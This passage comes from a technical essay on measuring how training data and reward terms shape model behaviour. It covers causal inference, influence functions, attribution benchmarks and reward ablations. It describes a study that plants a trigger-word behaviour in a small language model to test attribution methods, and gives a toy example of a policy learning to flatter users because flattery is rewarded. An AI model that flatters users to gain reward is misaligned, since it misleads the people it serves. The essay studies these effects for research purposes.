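With ten copies, the effects of the individual copies add up to 0, 0.02 or 3.9, depending on the design. All three figures are correct averages, but none equals the effect of the group. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that smaller subsets are better for detecting the influence of large groups of examples, and larger subsets for detecting the influence of small groups. Putting all ten copies in one block and randomising the block would give the group's effect under any design, but someone has to suspect the group before training starts.

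### What DML could add to a randomised design

Since the propensity is known, the treatment residual is exactly D − 1/2, so a bad outcome prediction can't bias the estimate, though it may fail to make it more precise. A developer could use cross-fitting to predict each run's outcome from the other blocks it contained, then subtract the prediction. If this removed 75% of the variance, the standard error would halve, as it would with four times as many runs.

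The possible gain is limited by noise that no data block explains. Two runs on identical data end in different models, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, estimated how large this noise is relative to the variation caused by the choice of training subset. Their three ratios imply the following limits for an analyst who could predict the effect of every subset perfectly:

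| Model and data | Seed variance ÷ subset variance | Smallest standard error, relative to no adjustment | Equivalent increase in runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, images (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 88% | 1.3 times |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 53% | 3.6 times |
| BERT, question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 40% | 6.3 times |

A real learner would gain less, because it has to learn the effects of subsets from the same runs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a datamodel fitted to 300,000 runs without regularisation predicted worse than a well-regularised one fitted to 10,000. Ten runs are too few to train an outcome model at all, so DML can help only when the experiment is much larger.

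### Scoring the shortcuts

Few developers can train thousands of models, so researchers have proposed many cheaper methods that give each training example a score for its influence on an output. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the usual test of such methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output of interest.
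3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test inputs.

The randomised experiment therefore serves as the answer key. Vary and colleagues show that the key itself contains errors, because each subset gets only a few retrainings. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and each subset has R retrainings, then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks from its true value ρ to

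ρ / √(1 + λ/R).

At the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect method would score about 0.77 with five retrainings per subset and 0.47 with one. A researcher who compared scores across datasets could easily mistake the effect of noisy training for poor attribution.

The correction estimates the seed variance from at least two retrainings per subset and removes its contribution. Attribution methods also have random components of their own, so Vary and colleagues use a few ensemble members, from which they can forecast the score of a large ensemble. They also correct the bias in rank correlations computed from a small number of subsets M. This bias is 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1), where ρ here is the true rank correlation and τ is Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. On CIFAR-10, correcting this bias made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96.

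In the three settings in the table, the corrected method reproduced the standard five-seed score at the same accuracy with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. This reduction applies to testing an attribution method. A developer who wants to measure the effect of one data block directly still needs enough runs with and without that block.

A high LDS is also limited evidence about the effect of deliberately changing the data. LDS measures whether predictions rank random subsets correctly, so multiplying every prediction by ten would leave it unchanged. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic output from a small language model. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model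 noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens. Penalising selected tokens during training, instead of deleting documents, cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

### Two functions with the same name

Many of the methods that need less compute approximate an influence function. Data attribution does not inherit DML's guarantees, even though statisticians use the same name for the quantity behind DML's standard errors.

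For a statistician, the influence function describes how a target would move if the population contained slightly more observations of one kind. In the partially linear model, an observation with treatment residual V and noise U has influence

VU / E[V²].

The error of the DML estimate is approximately the average of these influences over the sample, so their spread determines the standard error. Extra observations would also change the nuisance functions, but Neyman orthogonality means that this change has no first-order effect on θ, so the formula needs no further term.

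In machine learning, the influence function approximates what would happen to a trained model's output f if one training example z had slightly more weight. Up to a constant, the answer is

−∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example, ∇f is the gradient of the output, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces the idea to Hampel's work in robust statistics in 1974.

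If the "model" is the residual regression and the output is θ itself, the second formula reduces to the first. For example, if a response has a tone residual of 0.8 and a score 0.5 above its prediction, in an archive where E[V²] is 0.16, its influence is 0.8 × 0.5/0.16 = 2.5. Leaving it out of an archive of 1,000 responses would lower the estimated effect of tone by about 0.0025.

DML and data attribution use influence functions differently. In DML, the treatment is tone, and the influence of each response is used to measure how uncertain the estimated effect is. In data attribution, the treatment is the presence of a training example, and the example's influence is the estimated effect. The data attribution formula contains no propensity or outcome model, so it can't be doubly robust.

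The formula is also unreliable for neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum around which the loss is roughly quadratic, and Park and colleagues found that estimators built on it did much worse than their own method, TRAK. TRAK replaces the network with a linear approximation and compresses its gradients by random projection. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Using too few projections can destroy this separation.

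Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words, and agreement between the families was low. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* explains that if two methods target the same counterfactual and disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Methods based on shared words may not target a counterfactual at all.

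### An almost exact answer for one model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids most of these approximations by differentiating through the entire training process. Each training update depends on the previous state of the model and the weights of the current examples. MAGIC works backwards from the final output through these updates, adding up how a small change in each example's weight would have altered each update. This gives the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight.

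Because the method holds the starting weights and data order fixed, it estimates how one specific model would have differed, whereas datamodels estimate an average over seeds. In potential-outcome terms, it aims to estimate the individual effect Y(1) − Y(0). This effect can't be observed for a person, but it can be for a training run, because a computer can repeat the run from the same seed.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested their method, MAGIC, by removing a random 1% of the training data and comparing predicted losses with actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best earlier methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, whereas those of the earlier methods were off by orders of magnitude.

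Accuracy declined as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes small changes best. In the example with ten identical copies, the derivative at the full training set could be close to zero for every copy, so their sum would miss the group's effect.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each output, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is a lot for thousands of test questions but reasonable for one summary figure. A reward model's length bias could be that figure if the developer defined it as the average score difference between fixed long and short versions of the same answers. The training procedure must also be smooth, so that small changes in the weights don't change the derivative abruptly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and finding a variant that is can take work. Only the developer could run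 MAGIC on a closed model, because it needs the training data, code and saved states.

### When the model collects its own data

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses it trains on, so removing one response changes both later updates and the responses the policy generates next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two counterfactuals that leave out the response's update. Replay keeps all later data as they were, while recollection lets the altered policy generate new data.

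Suppose a policy flatters the user with probability 50%, or log odds of 0. In round 1 it writes a flattering response and earns a reward, which raises its log odds to 1. In round 2 it therefore flatters with probability 73%, and any flattering response again raises the log odds by 1. Suppose it does flatter and finishes at 2. Replaying the log without the first update gives 1, so the replay effect of the first response is 1. Under re-collection, where the policy generates its round 2 response afresh, it would finish on average at 1 + 0.73 = 1.73 with the first update and at 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 without it. The effect is then 1.23, and the extra 0.23 arises because the first update makes the policy more likely to flatter in round 2.

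Rege gives an example in which the two effects have opposite signs, and proves that replay results can't in general identify the recollection effect, even if the analyst can replay every possible log. Recollection effects can be identified from logged data if overlap holds and the policy affects later data only through action probabilities that the analyst knows. Language-model training partly meets these conditions, since developers can compute the probability of each response, but long sequences of updates may leave very little overlap.

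### A planted behaviour and its confounds

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests whether attribution methods can find the rollouts (responses a policy writes during training) that taught the policy a behaviour. Its test harness, BehaviorTrace, plants a behaviour with a known cause. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, learns to answer one nonsense word, "frobnitz", with another, "QZXBT". A short supervised stage with ten examples first creates a weak association. Reinforcement learning then strengthens it with a large bonus for responses that contain QZXBT. Only a randomly chosen half of the rollouts in the first 200 of 1,000 steps are eligible for the bonus.

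Retraining confirmed the cause in an earlier, closely matched set-up that offered the bonus throughout training. Removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs with different seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts changed nothing. This is a real experiment on a reward signal and the strongest causal evidence in the paper.

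The attribution methods compare the gradient of each training step with the gradient that would make the model produce QZXBT. Around 40% of the rollouts they ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance. But ranking steps by the size of their gradient, without reference to QZXBT, reached 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate and matched or beat the best targeted method for two of the three seeds.

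The reason is the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others in its group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the group contributes no update. The bonus made rewards unequal, so it created large gradients in exactly the steps that contained the planted rollouts. Among the early steps that did update the model, every method performed close to chance.

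Nautiyal also compared individual responses, newly generated from the model at step 100. By then, 82 to 93% of them contained QZXBT. The test measured how often a method ranked a response with the word above one without it from the same group, so guessing gives 0.5. In one set of responses, a plain measure of fluency, the average probability that the model gave to the response's tokens, reached 0.724. The gradient comparison reached 0.669. After a linear adjustment for fluency, the results were:

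| Seed | Gradient direction (95% interval) | Gradient size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Generating new responses from the seed-1 model reduced its score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The planted behaviour was also unstable. Under identical settings, the three trained models produced QZXBT on 40%, 70% and 100% of the test prompts.

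The gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone did point in the expected direction for all three seeds, as long as Nautiyal built the target from real responses. Averaging the few relevant tokens with the rest of a long response seems to hide the signal. The signal may be weaker for a behaviour such as flattery, which has no single marker word.

### Would partialling out fluency and gradient size be sound?

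DML could subtract whatever fluency and gradient size predict without Nautiyal's assumption that the relationship is linear, but whether this subtraction is appropriate depends on the question being asked.

Subtracting a simpler measure is a reasonable way to test whether a gradient comparison contains information that the simpler measure lacks. A flexible learner would also capture a curved relationship with fluency that the linear adjustment misses. Responses to the same prompt should stay in the same fold, because the comparison takes place within groups.

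When the goal is to find what caused the behaviour, the same subtraction could remove part of the effect. The bonus increased the size of the updates, and the updates changed the policy, so gradient size is a mediator, like length in the example with supporting facts. A response containing QZXBT was fluent at step 100 because the model had already learned to produce it, so fluency was also partly a consequence of the training under study.

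Neither adjustment would create more outcomes, because the regression would compare thousands of responses from one model, and that model's behaviour is a single observation. If runs vary roughly as much as Nautiyal's seeds did (a standard deviation of 0.3), an experiment with three runs per arm would estimate the difference between arms with a standard error of about 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 72 runs per arm.

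BehaviorTrace already randomizes which rollouts can earn the bonus. Repeating the training with new random draws, or with the bonus switched off in half of the runs, would produce a proper trial with no confounders to adjust for.

### Regressions across released models

Analysts without the budget for such a trial could use the many reward models and language models that developers have released, often with some description of their data and training. They could regress a behaviour, such as length bias, on whether the developer balanced the preference data by length, controlling for model size, base model and release date as confounders.

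A sample of related models contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose there are 40 models in eight families of five. Models in a family share a base model and a data policy, so all five have the same treatment, and their length biases have a correlation of 0.8. The standard formula for clustered samples divides 40 by 1 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.2, which leaves the equivalent of fewer than ten independent models and would give flexible learners almost nothing to learn from.

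Cross-fitting has to keep each family of models within a single fold. If the analyst assigns models to folds at random, the learner trains on four siblings of a held-out model and can predict that model's behaviour from its family. With eight families, each learner can therefore train on seven at most.

Developers' choices are also correlated. A team that balances its preference data may also use better annotators, penalise length in the reward, and start with a newer base model. If every team that does one of these does all four, overlap fails and no method can separate their effects. If a few teams combine the choices differently, the estimate depends on those teams, which may have done so for reasons that also affect the outcome. Many of the relevant decisions are unpublished, so unconfoundedness is hard to defend.

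Released models can also interfere with each other, because a model trained on another model's outputs, or with another model as a judge, picks up some of that model's behaviour. Matched pairs, in which one developer releases two models that differ only in one documented training stage, offer better evidence. Comparing them needs no adjustment, although it still compares only two training runs.

### Changing one term of the reward

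Developers often run small experiments on the reward, called ablations. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to use software tools with a reward made of five terms, then retrained it with each term set to zero in turn. Removing the term for choosing the right tool name lowered a benchmark of multi-turn tool use by 6.0 points. Removing the term for correct arguments lowered a different benchmark by 4.2 points but raised the multi-turn score, apparently because the model went back to calling tools aggressively. One reward term can help one behaviour and harm another, and a single overall score would not show this.

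*Trust Your Memory* (2026) varied the weight of a reward term for confidence in the opening part of an answer, keeping the data and the number of training steps fixed. A weight of 0.3 gave the best overall result, about 1% better than no such term and 3% better than a weight of 0.7. A model that assumes a linear effect of the weight would miss this peak. Adding the reward's components instead of multiplying them lowered accuracy by 4.62%, so how the terms combine can matter more than the weight of one of them.

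Noise threatens these comparisons more than confounding does. Nautiyal found differences between identical runs, so a gap of 1% is believable only if it persists over several seeds. The earlier experiment that added a length-control signal is more convincing, because answers became around 30% shorter under all three sources of reward.

Setting a term to zero is also an imprecise treatment, because standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If five terms are independent and have equal variance, removing one reduces that standard deviation, and each of the other four then counts about 12% more. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of losing one term and strengthening the rest.

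Removing one term at a time uses runs inefficiently. With five terms, 18 runs provide three with the full reward and three without each term. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.82σ. A factorial design varies all the terms across the same runs. With 16 well-chosen combinations, each term is on in eight runs and off in the other eight, which gives a standard error of 0.5σ for every term with fewer runs. Because the design makes each term unrelated to the others, the contamination that affects regressions on several attributes can't arise.

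The factorial estimate averages over runs in which other terms are missing, and some of those runs may fail completely. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a policy trained without any of the auxiliary reward terms collapsed into calling tools repeatedly, and the run ended early, at about step 600. An average that includes such collapses is not very informative about a working system. A developer could instead vary each weight moderately, say between 75% and 125% of its usual value. This keeps the runs close to the working system but makes the effects smaller and harder to distinguish from seed noise.
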